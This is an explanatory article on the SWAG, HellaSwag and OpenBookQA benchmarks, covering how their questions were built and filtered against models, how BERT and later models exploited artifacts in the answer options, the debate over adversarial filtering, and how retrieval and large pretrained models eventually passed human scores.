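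This is probably because a sentence can be of normal length and no more surprising than a real caption, yet still use words or constructions that captions rarely use. Zellers and colleagues had also tried an older approach that filtered wrong answers using perplexity-based rules, but found that models could still exploit what was left.

SWAG's researchers deliberately filtered only for style, so they kept endings that are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. A model could reject that ending without reading the first sentence, and the researchers acknowledged that a broad definition of annotation artifacts might include such cases.

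### The crowd check

Filtering favours generated endings that resemble real ones, and some of them are reasonable continuations. A question with a reasonable distractor has two right answers, so Zellers and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the endings for every context. Each worker read a context with six endings, the real one and five that had survived the filter. They marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best.

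In the example from the instructions, someone sits on a fence, talks to the camera and points out horses. "Is shown riding a horse" is likely and the best ending, "rides a horse using a hose" is unlikely, and ", the horse in a plaza field" is gibberish.

The real ending became the right answer if the worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. The distractors came from the generated endings that the worker neither ranked best nor called gibberish. The researchers dropped a context if fewer than four usable endings remained, but they retried many of these contexts with new endings.

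The researchers made extra questions from cases where a worker ranked a generated ending first and the real one second. In these questions, the generated ending counts as correct. The training set has 25,618 of them, about a third of its total, and the development and test sets have none.

Workers ranked the real ending best in only 53.5% of contexts and preferred an ending written by the LSTM in the rest. They also called a third of the generated endings likely. Without the workers' check, a large share of SWAG's questions would have had a doubtful answer key.

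The workers' check was fairly weak. On the first 1,000 contexts, their agreement on the best and second-best endings was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zellers and colleagues considered this high enough to use a single worker for each of the remaining 112,000 examples, but it is modest by the usual standards. They also dismissed workers who put the real ending in their top two less than 55% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This removed careless workers, but it also favoured people whose judgment matched the captions. The dataset cost $23,000, or 20 cents a question.

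### First results

Zellers and colleagues tested models on three versions of each question, showing them only the endings, the whole second sentence, or both sentences. The scores are from the test set, for models trained on questions whose right answer is a real caption. GloVe gives each word a fixed vector.

| Model | Endings only | Second sentence | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 26.9% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
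| LSTM with GloVe | 31.8% | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 42.9% | 46.7% | 50.6% |
| ESIM with GloVe | – | 35.1% | 52.7% |
| ESIM with ELMo | – | 45.7% | 59.2% |

fastText is the word-counting classifier that had done so well on SNLI without the first sentence. With the extra training questions it reached 29.0% on SWAG's endings, 4 points above chance. Always choosing the shortest ending scored 27.0%. The filter had removed the crude clues, and the check by workers had not brought them back.

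The best model, ESIM with ELMo, scored far below the 88% that five crowd workers reached by majority vote. The extra questions with machine-written answers did not help it, and it scored 58.5% with them.

The middle of the table is less reassuring, because models beat chance without seeing the first sentence. An LSTM given only the endings scored 31.8% with GloVe and 42.9% with ELMo. The 11-point gain came from a better representation of the endings, and none of the filtering classifiers had used ELMo. ESIM with ELMo, the best model, was 21 points above chance on the second sentence alone, and the first sentence added another 13.5. More than half of its lead over guessing therefore did not depend on knowing what had just happened, though some of this may be legitimate, since part of common sense is knowing which events are unlikely anywhere.

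### Where the best model went wrong

Zellers and colleagues sampled 100 development-set questions that ESIM with ELMo had answered wrongly. They showed five workers the right ending beside the one the model had preferred, and asked which was better and why. The workers sided with the key 94% of the time and gave these reasons:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The right ending fits the situation better | 53.7% |
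| The model's choice is malformed or makes no sense | 18.1% |
| The model's choice is implausible in any context | 14.4% |
| Both endings seem equally likely | 12.0% |
| The model's choice only repeats what the context implies | 1.8% |

The researchers took this to mean that the model was already good at rejecting strange and implausible endings but lacked an understanding of physical situations. The first claim is generous, because almost a third of the reasons were that the model's choice was malformed or implausible in any context. A model that judged English sentences better could have avoided many of those mistakes without learning anything about the situation.

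Other mistakes fit the researchers' interpretation better. In one question, an old man rides a small bumper car, and the next sentence begins with "Several people". The model gave a 77% probability to "get in the parking lot" and 7% to the right ending, "get stuck with other bumper cars". Answering correctly requires knowing that bumper cars are not driven on roads or left in car parks. ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, would have helped little, because its only entry on bumper cars was that they are a type of vehicle. In another question, about a man making an omelette, the model gave a 93% probability to the wrong ending, in which he drops the pan onto a plate.

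### What the filter could miss

SWAG's filtering classifiers dealt only with style and focused mainly on the second sentence, so Zellers and colleagues thought subtle artifacts probably remained. They suspected that the stronger models, especially those with ELMo, were already using these artifacts, and suggested running the filter again with better language models and classifiers.

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, inspected the data and found that the LSTM's endings still repeated words and had other marks of machine writing. A better generator reduces such traces but does not remove them. HellaSwag, which SWAG's lead author and others built in 2019 by the same method, takes its wrong endings from GPT. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had a Google model check all 10,042 questions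 in HellaSwag's development set. The model found language errors in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending in 68.6% of questions. These figures are not directly comparable, because each question has three wrong endings. If errors occur independently, about 32% of wrong endings have one, which is a small difference from the right endings but one a model can use.

A classifier may learn to tell machine-written text from human writing. Partly for that reason, *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, introduced AFLite, a variant of adversarial filtering that writes no new options. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random splits and deletes the items that they predict most reliably, according to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020). On SNLI it cut the training set from 550,000 items to 182,000, and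 a strong model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%.

Even when items are deleted, the filter protects only against the kind of classifier that did the filtering. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. He removed the questions that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, which is below chance, while GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

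Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) report in *HellaSwag* that, within months of SWAG's release, BERT answered more than 86% of the questions correctly, largely by learning to recognise the LSTM's style.

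## Why was SWAG solved within months?

SWAG appeared in August 2018, and by October BERT-large had raised the best score from 59.2% to 86.3%, between one expert's 85% and the crowd workers' 88%. Even GPT, which OpenAI had released two months before SWAG, got 78.0% after fine-tuning. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times article *Finally, a machine that can finish your sentence* that BERT did as well as people, but Oren Etzioni, who headed the institute behind SWAG, told him that machines were still a long way from human common sense.

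BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, while SWAG consists of video captions. Zellers and colleagues wanted to know how that pretraining could prepare a model so well for SWAG.

### What BERT was using

"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" first varied the number of SWAG questions used to train BERT-large. The model did well after only 16, but it needed about 16,000 to come close to the human score, where it levelled off. People need no practice questions. Some of BERT's training must have gone into learning what the task was, but that should not take thousands of examples, so it was probably also learning something peculiar to SWAG.

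To find out why SWAG was solved so quickly, the researchers altered its questions, then trained and tested BERT-large on each version. In one version they removed the first sentence. In another they kept it but shuffled the words of every ending, so that the correct ending to the pianist question might read "keys her the nervously on fingers sets".

| What BERT-large received | Accuracy on the development set |
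|---|---|
| The full question | 86.7% |
| First sentence, with the words of each ending shuffled | less than 10 points lower |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

The third row is the most damaging to SWAG because BERT still picked the right ending three times out of four without seeing the first sentence. No model tested in the SWAG paper had scored above 47% without it. Zellers and colleagues reasoned that if a wrong ending looks wrong without any context, human-written endings must differ markedly from machine-written ones. In the last row, BERT had neither the context nor the word order, yet it scored higher than the best ELMo model had on intact questions.

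The shuffling result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers inferred from it that BERT was mostly matching words in the ending to words in the context, since it had not seen scrambled text in pre-training and its accuracy still fell only slightly. But a person could also solve the scrambled piano question, because "fingers" and "keys" go with a piano in any order. The ending-only experiments also have a limit, because they measure how much the endings give away to a model trained on them alone. A model trained on full questions could have used other information, although it would probably have used clues this easy to learn as well.

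### Why the filter had failed

Either the LSTM that wrote SWAG's wrong endings or the style classifiers that filtered them could have been at fault. To find out which, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT-large in place of the small classifiers, using two sets of endings for the ActivityNet captions. The LSTM wrote one set, and a GPT model fine-tuned on the captions wrote the other. Each question had three wrong endings and the real one, so guessing would give 25%.

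BERT's accuracy fell below 30% on the GPT endings but never fell below about 75% on the LSTM endings, however many rounds of replacement the researchers ran. A filter can only select from endings that have already been written, and the LSTM wrote too few that BERT could mistake for a person's. A better filter would therefore not have kept BERT from solving SWAG.

Using a better language model to write the endings would not have been enough either. In another experiment, the researchers had GPT write endings for a different kind of text, tried several filters on them, and tested BERT-large on the results. SWAG's original style classifiers lowered BERT-large's accuracy only slightly. When the smaller BERT was used as the filter, BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters, still scored 63%.

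### Did BERT understand anything?

Trichelair and colleagues ran the endings-only test independently. Their BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. These scores are lower than those above, but in both studies the model without context kept about four fifths of the full model's lead over guessing.

The two teams interpreted this differently. Zellers and colleagues called models like BERT "rapid surface learners". Trichelair and colleagues agreed that SWAG might be a poor test of common sense, but took the 10.9 points that BERT gained from the context as a sign that it had some "understanding" (their quotation marks) of the situation. The gain can look small only because BERT could already answer so many questions from the endings alone. It missed 30% of questions without the context, and adding the context cut that by more than a third. It is less clear whether the gain came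 from understanding, because BERT could also have improved by picking the ending whose words best suit the topic.

In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested models on SWAG without fine-tuning, so the models had no chance to learn the dataset's quirks. They joined each ending to its context and averaged the log probabilities that the model assigned to each word, given the others. The ending with the highest average counted as the model's choice. BERT-large scored 68.3% and RoBERTa-large 76.1%. Even GPT, at 60.3%, did slightly better than the ELMo model that had trained on all of SWAG.

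So BERT had already learned a good deal in pre-training, but that doesn't amount to common sense. A language model gives clumsy English a low probability, and the LSTM's wrong endings were clumsy, so a model could reach a fair score by choosing the best-written ending.

### HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues responded by building *HellaSwag*, a harder test of the same kind, using GPT to generate the wrong endings and BERT-large to filter them. They kept the ActivityNet captions, dropped the film descriptions, and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, on subjects such as making origami owls and surviving a bank robbery. One wrong ending to a passage on driving is an instruction to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

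Filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% on one-sentence endings that GPT wrote for WikiHow passages, but only to about 40% on two-sentence endings and about 50% on three-sentence endings. GPT has more chances to make mistakes in a longer text, and those mistakes help both BERT and people spot the wrong endings. The researchers chose two sentences, which they described as a "Goldilocks zone" where the endings are absurd to people but still fool the best models.

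The short ActivityNet endings fell outside that zone. Straight after filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%, because the filter had kept many wrong endings that were reasonable. On WikiHow, people scored 93.5% from the start. Crowd workers then removed the realistic wrong endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy on ActivityNet to 94% and BERT's to about 52%. The researchers kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers agreed best.

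| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| BERT-large | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Five crowd workers, by majority vote | 88% | 95.6% |

Half of the test questions come from activities and subjects missing from the training set, and BERT-large scored about 5 points lower on these than on the familiar ones. One of its mistakes was on a WikiHow article about excuses for unfinished homework, which recommends blaming technology. The correct ending adds that most people, including teachers, have had technical trouble. BERT gave that ending 29% and gave 62% to a muddled one about flying at high speed on a plane and a laptop that would not charge, which has more words related to technology.

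The researchers also tested models on one benchmark after training them on the other. BERT-large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, and 28% on the WikiHow part, which is hardly better than guessing. A model trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, although it had never trained on film captions. Zellers and colleagues concluded that solving SWAG had hardly required general common sense. The 34.6% exaggerates SWAG's weakness, however, because the filter had picked HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT, which scored only 46.7% on the same questions even when trained on HellaSwag itself.

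The scores without fine-tuning support the same conclusion. On HellaSwag's ActivityNet questions, Zhou and colleagues got 39.5% from BERT-large and 50.0% from RoBERTa-large, far below the models' SWAG scores. GPT's score fell from 60.3% on SWAG to 26.1%, as one would expect, because a fine-tuned copy of GPT wrote the wrong endings that it had to recognize as improbable.

### How long HellaSwag lasted

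Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) plotted models' accuracy on HellaSwag against the computing time used to pre-train them. By extending the line, they estimated that reaching the human score without better algorithms would take about a billion hours on a fast graphics card, or more than 100,000 years. In July 2019, two months after the first results, RoBERTa scored 85.2% on their public leaderboard.

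The last ten points on HellaSwag took longer. In October 2022, *Task Compass* reported human-level results for a combination of three models that had trained on many tasks at once. OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag*, a collection of published scores, lists the paper's best result as 96.1%, and its best for a single model as 95.6%. The same month, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, in *Two is Better than Many?*, came close to the top of several leaderboards by having the model DeBERTa judge each option as right or wrong on its own, much like the single-choice model that had done well on RACE. OpenCodePapers lists their HellaSwag score as 95.6% too, compared with 94.7% for DeBERTa trained the usual way.

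In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag with ten solved examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning on the dataset. It did better than people on the questions drawn from WikiHow (98.0% to 96.5%) but worse on those from ActivityNet (90.1% to 94.0%).

It is hard to say exactly when models passed people, because the human score rests on 200 questions from each source and is uncertain by about two points either way. All of these results fall inside that range. It is fair to say that models matched people in late 2022, about three and a half years after HellaSwag's release. The leaderboard closed to new entries in November 2024.

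### Faults in the new test

Later models did on HellaSwag what BERT had done on SWAG. Chizhov and colleagues, who found the language errors in HellaSwag's endings, also tested ten models on the questions with the context deleted. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. For 18% of the questions, all ten models answered correctly without the context, and for 75%, at least one did.

If the models had simply memorised the test, most of their unchanged answers would have been right. Many were wrong, including most of those from three of the smaller models. Chizhov and colleagues therefore blame the questions more than contamination, meaning the presence of test questions in the training data. They found that 85.1% of questions have at least one wrong ending containing something implausible in any context. One ending recommends improving a car seat's colour with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl,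 or vinyl seats". An ending's length is also a clue, since one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was right 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it was not.

They go too far in concluding that the context plays no decisive part in 68% of questions. A model may choose the same ending with and without the context because the ending is sensible both times. OLMo 2, one of the two largest models in the study, scored about 87% on HellaSwag with the context and 65% without it. It therefore kept roughly two thirds of its lead over guessing when the context was removed, while BERT kept four fifths on SWAG. The comparison is rough, because BERT had trained on endings without context and OLMo 2 had not. Still, HellaSwag does seem to be the better test, although a model can often pick the right ending without the context.

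In the same check, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged that 8.0% of questions had more than one good answer and 1.1% had a better answer than the one in the key. Two people who annotated a sample agreed with Gemini about as often as they agreed with each other. If these rates are right and also hold for the hidden test questions, a model that scored 96% matched the key on many questions that common sense cannot decide.

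Chizhov and colleagues still see some value in the scores. The intended answer is the most plausible option in the great majority of questions, so a better model will usually score higher. But they object to treating the scores as a measure of common sense in particular.

### Should researchers filter tests against models?

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag, and proposed building the next test the same way, with the best text generator and the best filter available at the time. They would consider the task solved only when this cycle could no longer continue. Their proposal started a debate about any test built by filtering.

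The best evidence for filtering comes from AFLite, the variant that deletes predictable questions instead of rewriting their wrong answers. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI's training items that survived AFLite, then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs made to catch models that rely on overlapping words. It scored 94%, 46% and 39% on the three types of trick in HANS. RoBERTa scored 88%, 28% and 22% when trained on all of SNLI, and 57%, 20% and 14% when trained on a random third. The filtered items produced the best scores, as one would hope if the deleted items had been teaching the model shortcuts. On other outside tests, filtering brought only small gains and in some cases slightly lowered scores.

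The filter also removed examples that did not depend on shortcuts. On the strictest version of the filtered SNLI, with 92,000 training items, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, a drop about a third as large as RoBERTa's. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may delete questions that are simply easy.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) treat this as a basic flaw. A test should cover all the skills a task requires, but a filter removes whatever the filtering model can already do, including skills that every good reader needs. A later model could lose one of those skills and its score would not drop.

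Bowman and Dahl also argue that filtering rewards models for differing from the filter model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each get 90% on a set of 1,000 questions, and that 30 of the 100 questions each one misses are the same. If researchers use the first model as the filter and keep only the questions it missed, it scores 0% on the new test and the second model scores 70%, because the filter removed the other 70 questions that the second model missed. A laboratory could climb the ranking just by training its model on different text from the filter model's, so that it made different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl would prefer larger tests with more careful labels, with questions chosen to defeat models used only as an occasional supplement.

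Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the size of these effects in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the development sets of four tests with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn, and ran all 18 models on every filtered set. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%.

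The ranking of the models changed depending on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places when it had done the filtering itself, and none rose. On SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labelled each item, stronger filters also left more items on which those people had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but whichever they were, the ranking comes to depend on the most disputed questions. They add that some changes in ranking are inevitable once all the scores are close to chance. On the study's two multiple-choice tests of common sense, which are the most similar to SWAG, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

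Much of HellaSwag's difficulty in 2019 was probably specific to BERT, since BERT-large was used to filter the dataset. RoBERTa has the same network as BERT-large, yet a single RoBERTa model scored 81.7% on HellaSwag, according to OpenCodePapers, 34 points more than BERT-large. On RACE, which was not filtered against BERT, RoBERTa's lead was 11 points. BERT-large still had the best score in the original HellaSwag paper, but the other models tested there were older or smaller.

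RoBERTa's pre-training data may account for part of the difference. On the leaderboard, RoBERTa led BERT-large by 46 points on the WikiHow questions and 23 on the ActivityNet questions. The web pages in its pre-training text probably included more writing like WikiHow's than BERT's books and encyclopedia did. Even the 23-point lead on ActivityNet is twice RoBERTa's lead on RACE.

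## What did OpenBookQA ask, and how was it solved?

OpenBookQA's builders also tested their questions on programs and kept only the ones the programs got wrong. But people wrote all of its options, and the programs tried to answer the questions instead of spotting machine-written text. Mihaylov and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, modelled the test on open-book exams, in which students may consult a textbook or their notes. Students don't have to memorise the book, so examiners can ask them to apply it to cases it never mentions.

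OpenBookQA's book is a list of 1,326 elementary science facts, averaging about nine words each. Mihaylov and colleagues took them from WorldTree, a collection of explanations for school science questions. They started with the 2,287 facts marked there as central to at least one explanation and kept those general enough to apply in several situations. Each of the 5,957 questions is based on one of these facts, so there are four or five questions per fact on average.

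### Two facts for one question

One question asks which of four things would let the most heat travel through: a new pair of jeans, a steel spoon in a cafeteria, cotton candy at a store or a Calvin Klein cotton hat. The relevant fact in the book is "Metal is a thermal conductor." To choose the spoon, a reader must also know that heat travels through a thermal conductor and that steel is a metal. Mihaylov and colleagues class both as common knowledge, which they expect the reader to already have.

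The reasoning is short, but a computer has trouble starting it. The question and the fact share no important word, and no option contains the word "metal", so a program that searches the book for the question's words has no way to find the fact.

Mihaylov and colleagues examined 100 training questions to see what knowledge they required. People could answer 21 of them without the supplied fact. For example, a worker used the fact that clouds produce rain to write a question about what clouds are like on a rainy day, but that fact isn't needed to answer "gray". The other 79 questions required an average of 1.16 extra facts each, most of them simple. The most common kind was a property of an object, such as a belt buckle being made of metal, followed by a category, such as granite being a rock.

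### Writing the questions

Mihaylov and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and put each question through these steps:

1. A worker receives a random fact from the book and thinks of a common fact that combines with it to give a new, true statement.
2. The worker turns the statement into a question with one right option and three wrong ones.
3. Software checks the form. The options must not contain negations such as "not" or "can't", and they must all have at most three words or all have at least four.
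4. The worker runs the question through two programs. A retrieval solver searches a collection of text for the question joined to each option, and picks the option with the best-matching sentence. A word-association solver picks the option whose words are most closely associated with those of the question.
5. If either program is right, or if the three best sentences that the retrieval solver found are enough to answer the question, the worker edits the question and tries again.
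6. Five other workers answer the question. It stays only if at least four of them are right.

Workers wrote 8,140 questions, and the check by five others removed 2,183 of them. The researchers' 92% figure for human accuracy is an estimate from the checkers' answers. An expert at Ai2 then reviewed the development and test sets, but not the training set. The researchers also kept the extra fact each worker had thought of in the first step, but warned that many of these facts were incomplete or only loosely related to the question.

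### Scores at release

Mihaylov and colleagues first tried four programs that had done well on school science exams, without retraining them. PMI picks the option whose words appear most often with the question's words in 280 gigabytes of text. TableILP searches tables of facts for a chain linking the question to an option, and TupleInference does the same with short statements extracted from text. DGEM is a neural network that predicts whether retrieved sentences entail an option.

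| System | What it worked from | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TupleInference | Outside text | 17.9% |
| PMI | Outside text | 21.2% |
| TableILP | Tables of facts | 23.4% |
| DGEM | Outside text | 24.4% |
| Plausible answer detector | Options only | 49.6% |
| Odd-one-out solver | Options only | 50.2% |
| Question match | Question and options | 50.2% |
| Crowd workers | Their own knowledge | 91.7% |

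None of the four science programs reached the 25% chance level, partly because of the filter. Workers had to rewrite any question that the retrieval solver got right with its usual text, so with that text it scores 0% on OpenBookQA. The other programs rely on similar text and searches, so they tend to fail on the same questions. TableILP also had no answer to 24% of the questions because its tables were too small. These programs' scores therefore make the questions look harder than they were. Access to the book raised TupleInference to 26.6% and barely changed DGEM's score.

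The last three programs in the table are LSTM networks that Mihaylov and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA's questions, without the book or any outside text. The plausible answer detector takes only the answer options as input. It learns which options could be the answer to some science question, and options like "a magical place" or "flying cats" rarely are. The odd-one-out solver also takes only the options and picks the one least like the other three. It works because the three wrong options that a worker invented often resembled each other. In the heat question, the wrong options are jeans, cotton candy and a cotton hat, so a person could guess the spoon without knowing the question.

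The question-match network, which compares the question with each option, did no better than the odd-one-out solver. So at this stage, reading the question added nothing that a network could not get from the options. The networks without outside knowledge also tended to get the same questions right or wrong. All of them were right on 34.4% of the development questions, and all were wrong on 23.6%.

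### The oracle experiment

Models still got half of the test questions wrong, and the difficulty could have been finding the right facts or combining them. To separate these possibilities, Mihaylov and colleagues ran an *oracle experiment*, in which researchers give a model information that it would normally have to find. They extended the question-match network to also read a set of facts and weigh each one by its relevance. In one run they gave it the exact science fact from which the worker had written each question, and in another they added the worker's own extra fact.

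Banerjee, Pal and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with BERT-large in *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering*, so we can compare a network with little pre-training to one with a great deal.

| Facts supplied | LSTM reader (2018) | BERT-large (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 60.4% |
| The right science fact | 55.8% | 74.4% |
| The science fact and the worker's extra fact | 76.9% | 92.0% |

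The science fact alone raised the LSTM reader's score by less than 6 points, and the extra fact raised it by another 21. Mihaylov and colleagues concluded that better retrieval should help a lot. They attributed the remaining 15-point gap between the reader and people partly to the poor quality of some extra facts and partly to the difficulty of linking facts. With the same facts, however, BERT matched the human score. Combining two short sentences was evidently no longer an obstacle, and most of what BERT still lacked in 2019 was knowledge.

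But the extra fact may also give away the answer, because the worker who wrote it already knew which option was correct. "Steel is made of metal" contains a word that appears in only one option, so a model could choose the spoon by matching "steel" and ignore the book. Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2019), in *What's Missing*, ran into this problem when they asked workers to write the missing facts for OpenBookQA questions, and the workers often repeated part of the science fact or linked the question straight to the answer. The 92.0% is therefore a generous estimate of how well BERT could combine facts. The 74.4% is more trustworthy, because the science facts were written before the questions.

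### Searching for the missing fact

A model given the right science fact still has to find the knowledge that links that fact to the question or the answer. Khot and colleagues examined 75 questions and found a gap between the science fact and the answer in 86% of them, and between the question and the science fact in 44%. For example, a reader asked what can make Kool-Aid disappear has to know that Kool-Aid is a liquid to see that a fact about evaporating liquids is relevant.

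The GapQA model first picks the key phrase in the science fact, such as "metal". It then searches ConceptNet and 14 million science-related sentences for a relation between that phrase and each option. With the right science fact supplied, GapQA scored 59.4%, compared with 55.8% for the earlier reading model. GapQA used no large pre-trained model, and BERT scored higher without being given any facts.

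Banerjee and colleagues' system had to find both facts, as the test intended. It turned each option into a statement, such as that a red-tailed hawk searching for prey will probably swoop down on a gecko. It retrieved a related fact from the book, "hawks eat lizards", and then searched again using the words that appeared in either the statement or the fact but not in both. "Hawk" was dropped because it appeared in both, but "gecko" and "lizard" stayed among the search terms, and the search found the sentence "Every gecko is a lizard."

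| What BERT-large received | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No facts | 60.4% |
| Facts from the book, found by word matching | 61.6% |
| Facts from the book, found by a trained retriever | 66.2% |
| Those facts plus retrieved common knowledge | 70.0% |
| The same, with weaker options set aside and scores combined | 72.0% |

Retrieving more facts did not always improve accuracy. With two facts per option, the right science fact was among those retrieved for the correct option in 293 of 500 questions, and accuracy was 66.2%. With ten, it was among them in 405 questions, but accuracy fell to 65.2%. The extra sentences led BERT to some wrong answers, and BERT also tended to score an option higher when similar sentences were repeated.

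The search also raised the scores of wrong options. When asked which animal eats plants, the system found "Leopard geckos eat mostly insects", which raised the score of "leopards". Failed searches and distracting facts like this one caused about 85% of the system's errors. Most of the other errors were on questions that needed a comparison neither fact settled, such as which brake pads would stop a car quickest.

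### Aristo

Ai2 had been working on retrieval for years. Its Aristo project began in 2014 with the aim of answering school science questions reliably. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade science exam. The best system in 2016 had scored 59.3%.

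Aristo combined eight programs, but the two based on BERT and RoBERTa contributed most of its performance. For each answer option, these two programs retrieved sentences from a large collection of text and placed them before the question in the input, much like a RACE passage. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned both programs in stages, first on RACE, which is not specific to science, and then on science questions, including OpenBookQA's training set.

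Aristo's developers examined 30 questions that its RoBERTa program had answered wrongly. In 17 of them, no retrieved sentence supported the right answer, and the program had good support in only 4. They concluded that Aristo would answer the vast majority of questions correctly once it had suitable knowledge. A sample of failures cannot establish that, because it does not show how often Aristo was right without suitable sentences. The result does fit the oracle experiment with BERT, in which supplying the facts removed most of the errors.

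Clark and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa on the options alone, and it got 38% of the exam questions right. Mihaylov and colleagues' much weaker network had scored 49.6% on OpenBookQA. The exam writers had apparently left fewer clues in their options than the crowd workers had.

Aristo's RoBERTa model scored 77.8% on OpenBookQA's public leaderboard, while an ordinary RoBERTa without retrieved text scored 64.8%, according to *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (2020). Aristo's model used retrieved text, but it had also trained on RACE and other exams, so retrieval alone may not explain the 13-point difference. *UnifiedQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020) lists 75.7% for a RoBERTa without retrieved text and credits that score to the Aristo project. If that model had the same training as the one on the leaderboard, retrieval added only about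 2 points and the extra training questions about 11.

### Knowledge inside the model

A model can also learn the facts in pre-training, so that it doesn't have to look anything up. Khashabi and colleagues built UnifiedQA on T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that takes in text and generates text. The model reads the question followed by all four lettered options and writes an answer, which software matches to the closest option. This lets T5 compare the options, whereas BERT and RoBERTa had scored each one separately. Khashabi and colleagues trained UnifiedQA on eight question-answering datasets of different kinds, including SQuAD, RACE and OpenBookQA, and then fine-tuned it on one test at a time.

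| Model | Parameters | Without retrieved text | With retrieved text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.3 billion | 60.4% | 72.0% | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa, Aristo version | 0.3 billion | 75.7% | 77.8% | 2.1 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 84.2% | 84.2% | 0 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 86.0% | 87.2% | 1.2 |

A difference of 1.2 points is 6 of the 500 test questions, so retrieval had almost stopped mattering on OpenBookQA by 2020. It still helped on QASC, a science test with eight options per question, where retrieved text raised UnifiedQA from 78.5% to 89.6%. OpenBookQA's facts are so elementary that a large enough pre-training corpus probably contains most of them many times.

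UnifiedQA's OpenBookQA score fell from 86.0% to 77.8% when Khashabi and colleagues left out OpenBookQA's own training questions and kept the other seven datasets. Those questions may have taught the model some science, and may also have taught it how crowd workers word a right answer, which had been enough for a small network to score 50%.

For a while, researchers kept up with these large models by giving smaller ones better access to outside knowledge. *QA-GNN* (2021) combined Aristo's RoBERTa with a graph network, which processes a map of concepts and the relations between them. The combined model had about 360 million parameters and scored 82.8%, a little under 5 points behind UnifiedQA. Later that year, *GNN is a Counter?* (2021) reported a graph-based model one thirtieth the size of UnifiedQA that beat it on the official leaderboard. Both systems started from a RoBERTa that already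 had Aristo's extra training and retrieved sentences. With an ordinary RoBERTa, QA-GNN added only 3 points, about as much as scores vary between training runs.

### Past the human score

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, October 2022) tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. With four solved examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, PaLM scored 84.4%, equalling T5. The researchers then had it write out its reasoning before each answer. In one solved example, about what poison would harm, the reasoning is that poison harms living things and that the tree is the only living thing among the options. The model was now expected to produce both the first fact, which is the kind the book would have supplied, and the second, which is common knowledge.

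Huang and colleagues improved PaLM further by training it on its own answers. PaLM answered each training question 32 times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct, without consulting the answer key. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to that answer.

| How PaLM answered | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.4% | 92.0% |
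| After writing out its reasoning | 86.4% | 93.0% |
| By majority vote over many attempts | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The best earlier result they list is 91.0%, so this was apparently the first published score above the human 91.7%, four years after the test's release. The lead is 13 or 14 questions out of 500. By December 2024, Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached 96%, and Borchmann's *In Case You Missed It* (2024) called OpenBookQA "essentially solved". That holds when the prompt lists all the options. Without the list, another model's score fell from 89% to 48%.

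### A closed-book test

None of these later evaluations supplied the book. UnifiedQA scored 86.0% from the question and options alone, and its version with retrieval received sentences from the Aristo project's text collection instead. PaLM's prompts contained solved questions but no science facts. Borchmann's prompts contained only the question, with or without the other options. The BERT-large model that led the leaderboard in early 2019 already worked without any outside knowledge.

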